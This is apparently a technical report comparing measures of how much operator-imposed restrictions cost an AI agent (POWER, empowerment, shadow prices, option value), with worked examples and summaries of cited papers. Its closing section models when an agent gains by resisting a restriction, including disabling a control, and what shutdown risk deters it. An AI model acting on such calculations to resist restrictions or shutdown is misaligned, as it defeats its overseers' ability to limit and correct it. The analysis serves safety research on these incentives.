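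*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) shows that similar tendencies appear under many ways of making decisions, as long as changing some parameter can redirect the agent towards different outcomes. This makes the symmetry argument less dependent on perfect optimisation, but it still describes tendencies across many parameter settings and does not measure the loss to one particular agent.

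### Why not use empowerment?

*Empowerment*, an older measure that Christoph Salge and colleagues described in 2014, does not use an objective. It is the most information an agent's actions can carry about what the agent will observe *n* steps later. In a deterministic world with a finite number of states, its value in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of observably different states the agent can reach. In the project example, empowerment is 2 bits without a restriction, 1.58 under X and 1 under Y, so it ranks the two restrictions in the same order as POWER with uniform rewards.

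Turner and colleagues prefer POWER partly because empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of *n* and ignores how much the agent discounts later rewards. In one of their examples, empowerment depends on whether *n* is odd or even and doesn't converge as *n* grows, whereas POWER always has a limit as γ approaches 1.

Their other objection is that empowerment is measured at one moment at a time. Suppose an agent passes through one of two rooms and then one of two gardens. In the first building, each room leads to its own garden. In the second, both rooms lead to both gardens, so the agent can combine its favourite room with its favourite garden. Empowerment is 1 bit after each step in both buildings. With uniform rewards and both steps counted equally, however, the agent's expected total is about 1.23 in the first building and 1.33 in the second. A rule that ties each garden to one room therefore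 reduces what the agent can achieve without reducing its empowerment at either step.

The paper acknowledges that a version of empowerment based on whole paths might fix this. Empowerment also has the advantage that nobody has to choose a distribution over objectives. But it treats all distinguishable outcomes as equally important, so ten pointless projects would raise it just as they raise POWER with uniform draws.

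### Gallow's criticism

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks whether an agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to seek power. Because he uses random desires himself, his criticism is of how we interpret the results, not of averaging over goals. He argues that if "power" means the ability to pursue your own ends without incurring costs, having more of it is trivially useful, as free birthday candles are. What counts as power in this sense also depends on the agent's ends.

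Tarsney replies that even elementary results of this kind have consequences. An agent may accept a loss or a risk to get a larger set of options. The results also cover survival and free information, because both leave the agent with at least as many lotteries to choose from. The reply also applies to restrictions. Removing options obviously can't help an ideal agent, but it isn't obvious how much it hurts, and POWER gives a number for the average objective.

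Gallow's objection to defining power as having more options is more damaging. More options take longer to consider, and other people may resent whoever has them. The version of POWER for imperfect agents can account for the extra thinking time if the agent chooses worse when it has many options. Resentment has to be included in the model of how the world responds to the agent. Standard POWER captures neither by default, so it may overstate what an agent loses when an operator removes some of its options.

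He also criticises earlier formal work, including that of Turner and colleagues, for assuming that agents care only about outcomes and not about how they reach them. An agent that wants to calculate digits of π might dislike any interruption, even one that gives it more options later. We could include the route in each state's description, but this changes the number of states and therefore POWER, as in the call-budget example.

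Gallow finds that random desires favour choices that *allow* more choices later, even if they don't *guarantee* them. In his example, an agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face another choice if it survives. Random desires often favour roulette, and POWER can too. Suppose that surviving one round gives the agent two lasting options, while the safe choice gives it one. With uniform rewards, playing has an expected POWER of 1/6 × 1/2 + 5/6 × 2/3 = 0.64, compared with 0.5 for the safe choice. A rule that forbids roulette would therefore count as a loss of 0.14, even for an agent that wants above all to stay alive.

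## What does a shadow price say about tightening a limit?

The shadow price of a limit, such as a cap on tool calls or spending, is the rate at which the agent's attainable value changes as the limit moves. In the call-budget example, the shadow price at a cap of 1.5 calls is 3, so raising or lowering the cap by a tenth of a call raises or lowers the attainable value by 0.3. Like attainable-utility loss, the shadow price depends only on the agent's own objective. But it describes the effect of a small change, and it can badly underestimate the loss from a large cut.

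*Characterizing Shadow Price via Lagrangian Multiplier for Nonsmooth Problem* (Gao, 2019) traces the shadow price to the economist Jan Tinbergen in the 1930s. Leonid Kantorovich later showed that a shadow price equals a Lagrange multiplier, which is a penalty per unit of the limited quantity that can replace the limit.

### Turning a limit into a charge

A constrained Markov decision process, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, adds a cost to each step and a budget *b* for the total. Let $V^{\pi}$ be the expected discounted reward of policy π and $C^{\pi}$ its expected discounted cost. The attainable value with budget *b* is then

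$$V(b) = \max_{\pi} V^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad C^{\pi} \leq b$$

The cost could be tool calls, tokens or tons of carbon dioxide. This model discounts costs as well as rewards, so with γ = 0.95, a call made 14 steps from now uses about half as much of the budget as a call made now. The call-budget example has no discounting, so *b* is the average number of calls.

Now suppose the operator drops the cap, charges the agent λ per unit of cost, and credits it with λ*b*, the charge on a full budget. The agent then maximises the *Lagrangian*, $V^{\pi} + \lambda(b - C^{\pi})$. The most it can get is

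$$d_b(\lambda) = \max_{\pi}\left[V^{\pi} - \lambda C^{\pi}\right] + \lambda b$$

This total is never less than V(*b*), because the best policy that keeps to the cap is still available, and under that policy the credit is at least as large as the charges. The multiplier is the charge that minimizes the total. Finding it is called the *dual problem*.

The table shows the totals in the call-budget example with a cap of 2.

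| Charge per call | Jobs worth more than the charge | Value minus charges | Credit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6, 3 and 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 6 and 3 | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| 2 | 6 and 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 10 |

The lowest total is 9, which equals the most the agent can attain under a cap of 2. Any charge from 1 to 3 gives this total.

### Why the multiplier is a slope

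Let λ\* be the multiplier for budget *b*, and suppose the lowest total equals V(*b*), as it does in the table. If the operator changes the budget by *h* and keeps the charge at λ\*, only the credit changes, so the total moves by λ\**h*. The total is still an upper bound on attainable value, which gives

$$V(b+h) \leq V(b) + \lambda^{*} h$$

When *h* is positive, this means that the agent gains at most λ\* per extra unit of budget. When *h* is negative, it means that the agent loses at least λ\* per unit removed. If the value curve has a single slope at *b*, both rates must equal that slope, so

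$$V'(b) = \lambda^{*}$$

Economists call this an envelope result. The agent may change its policy when the budget changes, but we can calculate the slope without knowing how.

The result depends on three conditions. The first, *Slater's condition*, is that some policy uses strictly less than the budget. Doing nothing usually satisfies it, but not when the budget is zero, and the result can then fail. For example, if attainable value grew like the square root of the budget, its slope at zero would be infinite, and no finite penalty per unit of budget used could replace the limit.

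The agent must also be able to randomise. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gives the example of a firm that decides each period whether to keep or replace an engine, and can replace it in at most 20% of periods (after discounting). Without randomisation, the best policy within this limit never replaces the engine and is worth 3.45. A policy that replaces a worn engine with probability 0.41 reaches the limit and is worth 4.67.

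In the call-budget example, if the agent can't randomise, its value rises in steps from 0 to 6, 9 and then 10 as the cap increases. The slope between whole numbers is 0, yet cutting the cap from 1 call to 0.9 lowers the agent's value by 6. The charge also stops matching the cap. At a cap of 1.5, the lowest total is 7.5, but the agent attains only 6.

The third condition is that the curve has no kink at *b*. The call-budget curve has one at every whole number up to 3:

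| Cap | Attainable value | Valid multipliers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 or more |
| 0.5 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 to 6 |
| 1.5 | 7.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 to 3 |
| 2.5 | 9.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 to 1 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 |

At a cap of 2, one more call would raise the agent's objective by 1, and one fewer would lower it by 3. A standard solver may return 1, 3 or any number in between as the multiplier. Gao points out that every valid multiplier is an upper bound on the gain from relaxing a limit, and therefore recommends using the smallest. An operator considering a tighter limit needs the largest, which is 3 here.

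### Does the charge always match the limit?

A standard result for convex problems is that the lowest total equals the attainable value. Reinforcement learning isn't convex in the policy, because averaging two policies' action probabilities in each state doesn't generally average their rewards. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the two are still equal if rewards are bounded and Slater's condition holds.

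The main step is to show that V(*b*) is *concave*, which means that each extra unit of budget adds no more than the one before. For example, V(1.5) must be at least 7.5, because the agent can toss a coin at the start of a run to choose between its best policies for caps of 1 and 2. By the same argument, the curve never dips below a straight line between any two of its points.

Paternain and colleagues avoid relying on a single coin toss at the start by looking at how often, after discounting, each policy takes each action in each state. For any two policies, a third policy has frequencies that are exactly the average of theirs, and its reward and cost are also the averages of theirs.

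A neural network can represent only some policies. Suppose that for any policy, some setting of the network comes so close that the differences in action probabilities add up to at most ε in every state. Then the solution of the dual problem falls short of the true optimum by at most

$$\left(B_0 + \Lambda B\right)\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

where $B_0$ bounds the reward per step, *B* bounds the cost per step, and Λ is the sum of the multipliers when the limits are slightly tighter. With both bounds at 1, one limit with a multiplier of 2, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the shortfall is at most 0.3, compared with a maximum possible reward of 10. The paper concedes that most networks in use are not this flexible, because they output only the mean of a distribution and sometimes its variance.

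The paper also reports a small test in which an agent crosses a grid by one of two bridges and must avoid the unsafe one with 99% probability. When the algorithm computed the best policy exactly for each charge, the gap effectively vanished. The gap grew when the designers grouped squares so that the agent had to behave the same way throughout each group. With very large groups, the agent couldn't learn a successful policy.

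A gap makes the shadow price less informative. If the lowest total is *g* higher than the most the network can attain, the agent loses at least λ\*Δ − *g* from a cut of size Δ, instead of at least λ\*Δ. For cuts smaller than *g*/λ\*, the shadow price no longer guarantees any loss.

### Large cuts cost more than the price suggests

The inequality V(*b* + *h*) ≤ V(*b*) + λ\**h* holds for changes of any size. If the operator cuts the budget from *b* to *b*′, the loss is therefore at least the price at *b* times the size of the cut. We can also start from the tighter budget *b*′ and apply the inequality to an increase, which shows that the loss is at most the price at *b*′ times the size of the cut. Together,

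$$\lambda(b)\,(b-b') \ \leq\ V(b) - V(b') \ \leq\ \lambda(b')\,(b-b')$$

In the call-budget example, suppose the operator cuts the cap from 2.5 to 0.5. The shadow price is 1 at the old cap and 6 at the new one, so the loss from this cut of 2 must be between 2 and 12. The actual loss is 9.5 − 3 = 6.5, more than three times the estimate of 2 based on the old price.

The shadow price underestimates the loss most when the agent isn't using its whole budget. At a cap of 4, the agent has a call to spare, so the shadow price is 0. But if the cap is cut to 0, the agent loses the full value of 10 that it could have achieved.

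Adding up the price at every point along the way gives the exact loss:

$$V(b) - V(b') = \int_{b'}^{b} \lambda(x)\,dx$$

The kinks don't affect this sum because each occupies a single point. For the cut from 2.5 to 0.5, the shadow price is 1 per call for the first half-call, 3 for the next full call and 6 for the last half-call, so the sum is 0.5 + 3 + 3 = 6.5.

An operator can approximate this by tightening the cap half a call at a time and looking up the new shadow price before each step. If the operator uses the largest valid shadow price at each kink, the four estimates are 0.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 3, which add up to the correct 6.5. If the operator uses the smallest, they add up to only 4.

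An upper bound on the loss from a cut depends on the shadow price at the new budget, which the operator may not know before making the cut. *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Singh, 2021) shows that this price is at most the range of possible rewards divided by the slack, which is the amount by which some policy undershoots the budget. In the call-budget example, rewards range from 0 to 10 and doing nothing uses no calls, so the price at a cap of 2 is at most 10/2 = 5. Cutting the cap from 2.5 to 2 therefore lowers the reward by at most 2.5, and the actual loss is 0.5. At a cap of 0.5, the price is at most 20, so the bound on the loss from cutting the cap from 2.5 to 0.5 is 40, which is uninformative because the agent had at most 10 to lose. The bound is useful only when the cut is smaller than the slack that remains afterwards.

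### Several limits at once

With several limits, each one has its own multiplier, but the multipliers can't always be interpreted separately. For example, if the operator allows an average of half a call to each tool on the job worth 10 that needs both a search tool and a browser, the agent does the job half the time and achieves 5. Relaxing either cap alone gains nothing, while tightening either one lowers the agent's value by 10 per call. Any two multipliers that add up to 10 are valid, so a solver might report 10 for search and 0 for the browser. An operator who relied on that 0 would wrongly conclude that tightening the browser cap has no effect.

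Strict compliance with several limits also takes more data. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) analyzes an algorithm that learns how its environment works from samples. If the algorithm may exceed each limit by a small amount, the bound on the number of samples it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of limits. If it must not exceed any limit, the bound grows with the cube of that number. These are upper bounds, so an algorithm may need fewer samples in practice.

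### Learning the multiplier

For small problems, a computer can find the policy and the prices exactly by linear programming. Larger problems need a method that adjusts the multiplier during training. The most common is *dual ascent*, which raises the charge when the agent exceeds its budget and lowers it when the agent underspends:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \max\left(0,\ \lambda_t + \eta\,(C^{\pi_t} - b)\right)$$

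Here η is the step size. Overman and Bayati's method adjusts its oversight penalty with an update of the same form.

Suppose the call-budget agent has a cap of 1.5, the charge starts at 0 and η is 0.5. The agent always chooses the best set of jobs at the current charge, including any job that only breaks even. It first does all three jobs, which is 1.5 calls over the cap, so the charge rises to 0.75. The agent still does all three, and the charge rises to 1.5. The agent then drops the job worth 1, and the charge rises by 0.25 per update, reaching 3 on the eighth update overall. After that, the charge alternates between 3.25, where the agent makes one call, and 3, where it makes two.

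The average is now 1.5 calls, as required, although the agent never makes 1.5 calls in any round. This is why Buckley and colleagues' algorithm returns a random mixture of all the policies it tried, not just the last one.

In each of the first eight rounds of this example, the charge is below the true price of 3 and the agent exceeds its cap. A multiplier therefore shows how hard the algorithm is currently pushing the agent's costs towards the limit, and it is informative about the agent's loss only once those costs have settled.

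Even after a multiplier stops changing, its value can depend on where it started. With a cap of 2 and the same step size, a multiplier that starts at 0 stops at 1.5, and one that starts at 10 stops at 3. Both are valid multipliers, but only the second equals the loss from tightening the cap.

Dual ascent reacts to the sum of all past overspending, which can make the multiplier overshoot and oscillate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a refinement by Adam Stooke and colleagues that borrows the PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controller from engineering. This controller also reacts to the current overspend and to how fast it is changing. The extra terms dampen the oscillations, but they make the multiplier an even less reliable estimate of the shadow price while the agent's costs are still changing.

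*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) calculates new multipliers from scratch at each update. The algorithm searches for the best small change to the current policy that keeps the estimated cost within the limit. The resulting multiplier is the limit's shadow price for that update only, and may differ a lot from its shadow price for the best policy overall. If the current policy has broken the limit and no small change would fix it, the algorithm reduces the cost without regard to reward, so that update gives no shadow price.

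They compared this method with dual ascent on simulated robots. In one task, a four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe zone. With dual ascent, the robot roughly kept to the limit until it learned to run properly, around the 350th update. Violations then spiked because the multiplier couldn't rise as fast as the robot improved. The shadow price of a restriction therefore depends on what the agent can do, and one measured on a clumsy agent may be far too low for a skilled one.

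Choosing a fixed charge in advance was worse. With a charge of 1, the robot incurred huge safety costs, and with a charge of 5 it never learned to earn any reward. The call-budget example shows how such jumps can arise, since the agent makes two calls at a charge of 2.9 and one at 3.1.

### A learned price and an exact one

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* also compares a learned multiplier with the exact shadow price in a simulated factory with a carbon budget. Each day the factory makes up to three units of a product using either dirty or clean energy, and it can store up to eight units. Demand switches at random between low and high. Each unit sells for 10, and storing an unsold unit costs 1. Making a unit with dirty energy costs 2 and emits 3 tons of carbon dioxide, while making one with clean energy costs 5 and emits 0.5 tons.

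With γ = 0.95 and no limit, the best policy earns 273.0. The simulation caps discounted emissions at 31.35 tons, 30% of what that policy emits. Under the cap, linear programming gives a best profit of 186.4 and a shadow price of 1.20 per ton. This price matches a hand calculation, because switching a unit from dirty to clean energy costs 3 more and avoids 2.5 tons of emissions, or 1.20 per ton.

The cap reduces attainable value by 86.6. The shadow price was 0 before the cap, so an operator relying on it would have expected no loss. Multiplying the shadow price under the cap by the 73.15 tons removed gives 87.8, which is slightly more than the actual loss because it is an upper bound.

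The survey then used Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, with dual ascent. Over ten runs, the multiplier rose from 0 and settled at about 1.40, 17% above the exact price. The learned policy earned 178.4 on average and emitted 28.4 tons. Using 1.40 to estimate the loss from the cap would give 102.4, 18% too high.

The gap most likely arose because the learner responded too weakly to the charge. At 1.20 per ton, the two kinds of energy cost the factory the same, and the exact policy randomises between them in one state. The Q-learning policy doesn't randomise, so it can only approximate the exact policy. At 1.40, clean energy is cheaper in every state, so a perfect planner would use only clean energy and emit at most 17.4 tons. The learner emitted 28.4 tons, so it was probably still using dirty energy even though clean energy was cheaper. A learner like this needs a higher charge than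 a perfect planner does to stay within the same budget.

The step size may also have contributed. The final multiplier was almost identical in all ten runs, although emissions varied widely, so the multiplier may have stopped changing before the policy settled.

### Prices in systems built on language models

*CLAUSE* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to question answering. Its system searches a knowledge graph, a database of entities and the relations between them, and selects evidence for a language model to read. One agent builds a small graph around the question, a second follows paths through it, and a third picks the text to pass on. The system has separate budgets for changes to the graph, steps taken and tokens selected, and it learns a price for each during training. The first agent makes a change only if its estimated usefulness exceeds the price of the change,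 much as the call-budget agent does only the jobs worth more than the charge.

An operator can run the same trained system with hard caps or with fixed prices. On questions that require two steps through the graph, its share of exactly right answers was 39.3 percentage points higher than that of GraphRAG, the strongest retrieval system it was compared with, and its latency was 18.6% lower. This compares whole systems, so it isn't evidence that the learned prices match the slopes of the value curve. The prices are also learned in training from limits on average cost, whereas a hard cap applies to every question and can produce a staircase curve with quite different slopes.

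### Using prices to set limits

Shadow prices can also help an operator decide how tight a limit should be. Suppose each tool call costs the operator 2, measured on the same scale as the agent's value. At a cap of 1.5, the shadow price is 3, so another call is worth more than it costs and the operator should relax the cap. At 2.5, the shadow price is 1, so the operator should tighten it. The best cap is 2, where the agent's value minus the operator's costs is 9 − 4 = 5, compared with 4 at caps of 1 and 3.

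The same reasoning applies to sharing a budget. If a second agent has two jobs worth 5 and 2, and the two agents have three calls between them, the calls are best used on the jobs worth 6, 5 and 3, so the first agent should get two calls and the second should get one. Any charge per call between 2 and 3 would lead both agents to choose these numbers on their own. But this depends on measuring both agents' values on the same scale, which is a judgement that can't be derived from the prices.

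### Restrictions without a shadow price

An outright ban has no budget to vary, so it has no shadow price. We can sometimes give it one by capping the probability of the banned action instead. In the project example, if the agent may choose A with probability at most *q*, its attainable value is 10*q* + 9(1 − *q*) = 9 + *q*. The shadow price is therefore 1 for every *q*, and lowering *q* from 1 to 0 reduces the value by 1, as restriction X does. If we instead cap the probability of choosing C or D, the shadow price is always 0, which matches restriction Y.

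In the engine example, the shadow price of the replacement budget is 6.09, and 6.09 × 0.2 = 1.22, which is exactly the difference in value between the best policy with the budget and the policy that never replaces the engine. In all three cases, the shadow price gives the full loss from a ban because the value curve is a straight line. When the curve bends, as it does for tool calls, we need the whole curve down to zero to find that loss.

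Some restrictions have no single natural quantity to vary. If an operator stops an agent from seeing a data source, we could imagine getting there gradually by adding noise, delaying the data or deleting entries at random. Each route would have its own loss curve and its own shadow prices. The total loss would be the same, because every route starts with full access and ends with none.

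## Do the measures agree?

Attainable-utility loss, option value and POWER each give one number for a whole restriction, but they don't all rank restriction X (which blocks project A) and restriction Y (which blocks projects C and D) in the same order.

| Measure | What it averages over | Loss from X | Loss from Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable-utility loss | Only the agent's actual objective | 1 | 0 |
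| Option value, *p* = 0.3 | The agent's forecast of whether A and B will fail | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| POWER | Independent uniform rewards, chosen by the analyst | 0.05 | 0.133 |

The POWER figures use a different scale, so we can compare the order of X and Y in each row but not the sizes of figures between rows. X harms the agent's objective more in the first row, and Y harms it more in the other two.

### One formula, three distributions

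All three rows come from the same calculation, which averages the attainable-utility loss over a distribution 𝒟 of reward functions *R*:

$$\text{loss}_{\mathcal{D}} = \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\pi \in \Pi} V^{\pi}_{R} - \max_{\pi \in \Pi'} V^{\pi}_{R}\right]$$

For attainable-utility loss, 𝒟 contains only the agent's actual objective, so no averaging is needed. For option value, 𝒟 is the agent's forecast. In the table, the agent sees a 0.7 probability that the projects will yield 10, 9, 4 and 1, and a 0.3 probability that they will yield 0, 0, 4 and 1. For POWER, the analyst chooses a broad distribution and rescales the result.

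The maximum is inside the average because the agent learns *R* before it chooses. If it learned nothing, it would lose 0.7 under X and nothing under Y, the same order as in the first row.

Turner's dissertation describes a case that combines features of option value and POWER. An AI doesn't know its objective at first, but a person will tell it later, so until then it maximises its expected performance over a distribution of plausible objectives. The distribution covers different goals, as in POWER, and represents what the AI might learn, as in option value.

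The shadow price is the slope of attainable value for the agent's actual objective, but we can also average this slope over a distribution of objectives. If we draw each job's value in the call-budget example uniformly between 0 and 1, the average shadow prices of the first, second and third calls are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, instead of 6, 3 and 1.

### Where agreement is guaranteed

Suppose one restriction removes everything that another removes, and possibly more. The stricter restriction leaves a set of policies Π₂ that lies inside the set Π₁ left by the milder one. For every reward function,

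$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_2} V^{\pi}_{R} \ \leq\ \max_{\pi \in \Pi_1} V^{\pi}_{R}$$

The stricter of two restrictions reduces what the agent can achieve by at least as much under every objective, and therefore also on average over any distribution of objectives. So attainable-utility loss, option value and POWER can never rank the two restrictions in opposite orders.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) adds the converse. If an agent can attain at least as much in one situation as in another under every utility function, then it can bring about in the first every future it can bring about in the second. This counts random mixtures of policies as available. So if neither situation's set of futures contains the other's, each situation is better for some objective.

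The measure doesn't have to be an average. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) train agents to account for how their actions affect others. They consider using the worst case over a set of possible value functions instead of the mean. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes that a measure of someone's power should increase strictly with how attainable each of their goals is. Removing options can't raise either measure.

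The guarantee allows ties. If the operator blocks B as well as C and D, the agent still picks A, so its attainable-utility loss is still 0. The option-value figure stays at 1.2 because B fails whenever A does, but the POWER loss rises from 0.133 to 0.3.

Tarsney explains why POWER is more sensitive here. Suppose the stricter restriction removes a lottery over outcomes that the agent can't recreate by mixing the lotteries it has left. The remaining lotteries form a convex set that doesn't contain the removed one, so a flat surface can separate them. The direction perpendicular to that surface gives a utility function under which the removed lottery is better than every remaining one. This is still true if the utilities change slightly, so POWER falls under any distribution that gives some probability to every region of possible utility functions.

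The guarantee does not cover two quantities from earlier sections. One is quasi-option value, the benefit of learning before choosing. Suppose the agent also has a fifth project that is certain to yield 10. The agent's quasi-option value is then 0, because it can pick that project without learning anything. If the operator blocks the fifth project, quasi-option value rises to 1.2, although the agent is 1.8 worse off.

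The other is the shadow price. With a cap of 1.5 calls, the shadow price is 3 and the agent can achieve 7.5. If the operator also forbids the jobs worth 3 and 1, the agent has half a call left over, so the shadow price falls to 0, but the agent can now achieve only 6. A low shadow price can therefore mean that other restrictions have left the agent with no use for more calls.

Tarsney thinks real agents will rarely, if ever, face options that are nested this way, because most actions rule out something that other actions leave open. Nesting is probably more common among restrictions. An operator who lowers a cap, adds to a block list or brings a deadline forward creates a nested pair. Approval rules with different refusal rates are nested too, if refusals are random and the agent can still fall back on B. An agent whose requests for A fail 3% of the time can imitate a refusal rate of 39%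 by randomly giving up on some of its requests. But different kinds of restriction, such as a cap and a ban, usually aren't nested.

### How the ranking can flip

Suppose that two restrictions, X and Y, each remove an option that the other leaves in place, and that each of these options is uniquely best under some objective. X removes A, which is uniquely best when the projects are worth 10, 9, 4 and 1. Y removes D, which is uniquely best when they are worth 1, 4, 9 and 10. Under the first objective, X lowers the best value the agent can achieve by 1, and Y doesn't lower it. Under the second, X doesn't lower it, and Y lowers it by 6 because B is the best option left.

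If the first objective has probability *w* and the second has probability 1 − *w*, the average loss is *w* under X and 6(1 − *w*) under Y. X therefore causes the larger loss when *w* is above 6/7, or about 86%, and Y does when *w* is below that.

The same argument works for any such pair. If X causes a loss of *a* under the objective that favours the option X removes, and Y causes a loss of *b* under the objective that favours the option Y removes, the ranking flips at *w* = *b*/(*a* + *b*). We can spread a little probability over all other objectives without changing the order, so either restriction can rank higher even when every objective has nonzero probability.

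The condition about being uniquely best is necessary. Suppose the agent picks a project at every step, and one rule forbids alternating between A and B forever while another forbids D. Neither rule removes every option the other removes. But under any objective, some other choice does at least as well as alternating, so the agent loses nothing under the first rule and can't lose more under it than under the second.

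To rank restrictions that aren't nested, we have to add an assumption about objectives. We could treat all the projects alike, in which case Y hinders the agent's objective at least as much as X does, because Y leaves fewer projects. *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations* (2023) gives another argument for counting options. If we value only flexibility but want to rank every pair of menus, counting options gives the ranking closest to containment. Neither argument uses information about the particular agent.

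Partial knowledge of the agent can be enough to establish the opposite ranking. Suppose the operator knows that the agent ranks the projects A, B, C, D and that none of them will fail, but doesn't know how much each is worth. Y then doesn't reduce the value the agent can achieve, and X reduces it by the difference between A and B. X reduces it at least as much as Y under every distribution consistent with this knowledge, so the operator doesn't need to choose between the distributions.

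### How often do they agree in practice?

In the project example, there are 14 ways to block some but not all of the projects, which gives 91 pairs of restrictions. Attainable-utility loss and POWER with uniform rewards rank 35 pairs in the same order and 8 in opposite orders. The other 48 are tied on at least one measure. All 8 conflicts are among the 55 pairs that aren't nested, and the measures agree on 17 of those 55.

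The evidence for more realistic environments is only indirect. The crate puzzle that Turner and colleagues used to test AUP suggests that attainable values for different goals are correlated, but they didn't measure the correlation. The puzzle may also make a correlation more likely, because their random rewards depend on the state of the whole grid. Once a crate is stuck in a corner, the agent can't reach any state where the crate is elsewhere, which affects almost any goal.

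The project example is very different because no objective loses from both X and Y. I expect the measures to agree more when a restriction affects something nearly every goal needs, such as energy or computing time, than when it bans a particular option.

There seems to be no published study that calculates attainable-utility loss, option value, POWER and shadow prices for the same restrictions. The closest is Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, which compares three measures of a person's situation:

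- *Empowerment:* how much the person's actions could influence what happens.
- *Goal revelation:* how much an observer could learn about the person's goal from what happens.
- *Goal attainment:* how likely the person would be to achieve each possible goal if they pursued it.

In the simulated version, goal attainment ranks situations the same way as the average attainable value over objectives that each reward a single outcome, so it is closely related to POWER.

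Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 situations. In each situation, the person had eight actions that led to five possible outcomes with random probabilities. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.75 for empowerment and revelation, 0.62 for revelation and attainment, and 0.58 for empowerment and attainment. At 0.58, two measures put about 79% of pairs in the same order.

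The measures agreed less often about which situation was best. Empowerment and revelation had the same best situation in 57.8% of environments, and revelation and attainment did in 41.8%. Most disagreements were small, since the best situation for attainment was on average at the 96th percentile for revelation. Agreement was lower in larger environments. With eight outcomes and twelve actions, the correlation between revelation and attainment fell to 0.56.

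Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that their simulation favours agreement between the measures, because every outcome is one of the person's possible goals. They also built an example where some outcomes aren't goals. A robot can let a person either flip seven switches that don't matter to any goal or reach any of four goals. Over three steps, empowerment is higher with the switches (9 bits) than with the goals (3.7 bits).

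This evidence comes from small random environments and from measures that only partly overlap with the ones in this report. If the results carry over to restrictions on AI agents, an operator could use almost any of the report's measures to separate mild restrictions from severe ones, but which restriction ranked as mildest would often depend on the measure.

### Matching the measure to the purpose

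To predict what a well-understood agent will prefer, an operator needs attainable-utility loss, because it is based on the agent's own objective. When our agent is sure of its projects, POWER would wrongly predict that it prefers X to Y.

If the agent expects to learn something before it chooses, the calculation has to include its forecast and becomes an option-value calculation. This also suits an operator who must decide now which tools to remove for the coming year, but the operator has to choose whose forecast to use. An agent that is certain A will succeed expects to lose nothing under Y, even if it would in fact need C 30% of the time. The operator needs the agent's forecast to predict what the agent will choose, though the operator's own forecast is better for predicting how much the agent will achieve.

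The shadow price is the most convenient measure for a small change to a cap that already limits the agent, and many solvers calculate it anyway. An operator can use it to compare, for example, an extra tool call with an extra thousand tokens. For a ban or a large cut, the operator should calculate the attainable-utility loss directly.

POWER is intended for agents whose objectives are unknown. Oberman rejects it as a measure of how much control a person loses to an AI adviser for two reasons. It requires a distribution over objectives, when the person has just one. It also mixes control with luck, since a state that brings high rewards whatever the agent does has high POWER. The second problem largely disappears when we measure restrictions. For example, if every project is worth 100 more, POWER rises but the loss from blocking A stays the same.

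Oberman measures the loss using the person's original utility function, as attainable-utility loss does, because empowerment doesn't measure what the person can still achieve by their own standards and containment leaves many pairs unranked.

An operator who restricts many agents at once may care more about the worst-affected agent than about the average. If the values 10, 9, 4 and 1 could belong to the four projects in any order, the average loss is 0.25 under X and 1.33 under Y. The largest possible loss is 1 under X and 6 under Y, a much wider gap than the one between the averages.

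## Does a larger loss give the agent more reason to resist?

A larger loss gives an agent more reason to resist a restriction only if resisting has a downside for the agent. If it has none, any loss is enough reason to resist.

### When resisting pays

Resisting means doing anything to make a restriction less likely or less effective, from arguing with the operator to disabling a control. Let *L* be the attainable-utility loss from the restriction. Let *g* be the chance that the operator imposes it if the agent does nothing, and *f* the lower chance if the agent resists. If resisting costs the agent *c*, measured on the same scale as *L*, then it pays when

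$$(g - f)\,L > c$$

Suppose resisting lowers the chance of a restriction from 50% to 10%. Restriction X, which blocks project A, causes a loss of 1, so the agent should give up at most 0.4 to resist it. Blocking both A and B causes a loss of 6, so the agent should give up at most 2.4. If A is sure to succeed, restriction Y, which blocks C and D, causes no loss and isn't worth resisting. An operator can weaken the incentive to resist by making resistance less effective, by making the agent give up more to resist, or by compensating the agent for its loss.

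Resisting may be risky. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the operator notices and switches the agent off. An agent that faces X can expect 9.5 if it does nothing and 0.95 × 9.9 = 9.4 if it resists, so it should do nothing. If it faces the block on A and B, the figures are 7 and 8.9, so it should resist. A shutdown risk of about 4% is enough to deter the agent from resisting X, but deterring it from resisting the larger block takes a risk of about 26%.

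Mild restrictions are easier to enforce, partly because they leave the agent with more to lose. The threat of shutdown can't deter an agent that is certain the operator will switch it off anyway.

### When resisting is free

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) considers an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to cause them to press it. These actions change only the probability that someone presses the button. They take no resources from the agent's other goals and don't affect what happens after the button is pressed or left unpressed.

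The theorem assumes that the agent meets six conditions:

- *Option set independence:* its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available.
- *Transitivity:* if it likes one prospect at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, it likes the first at least as much as the third.
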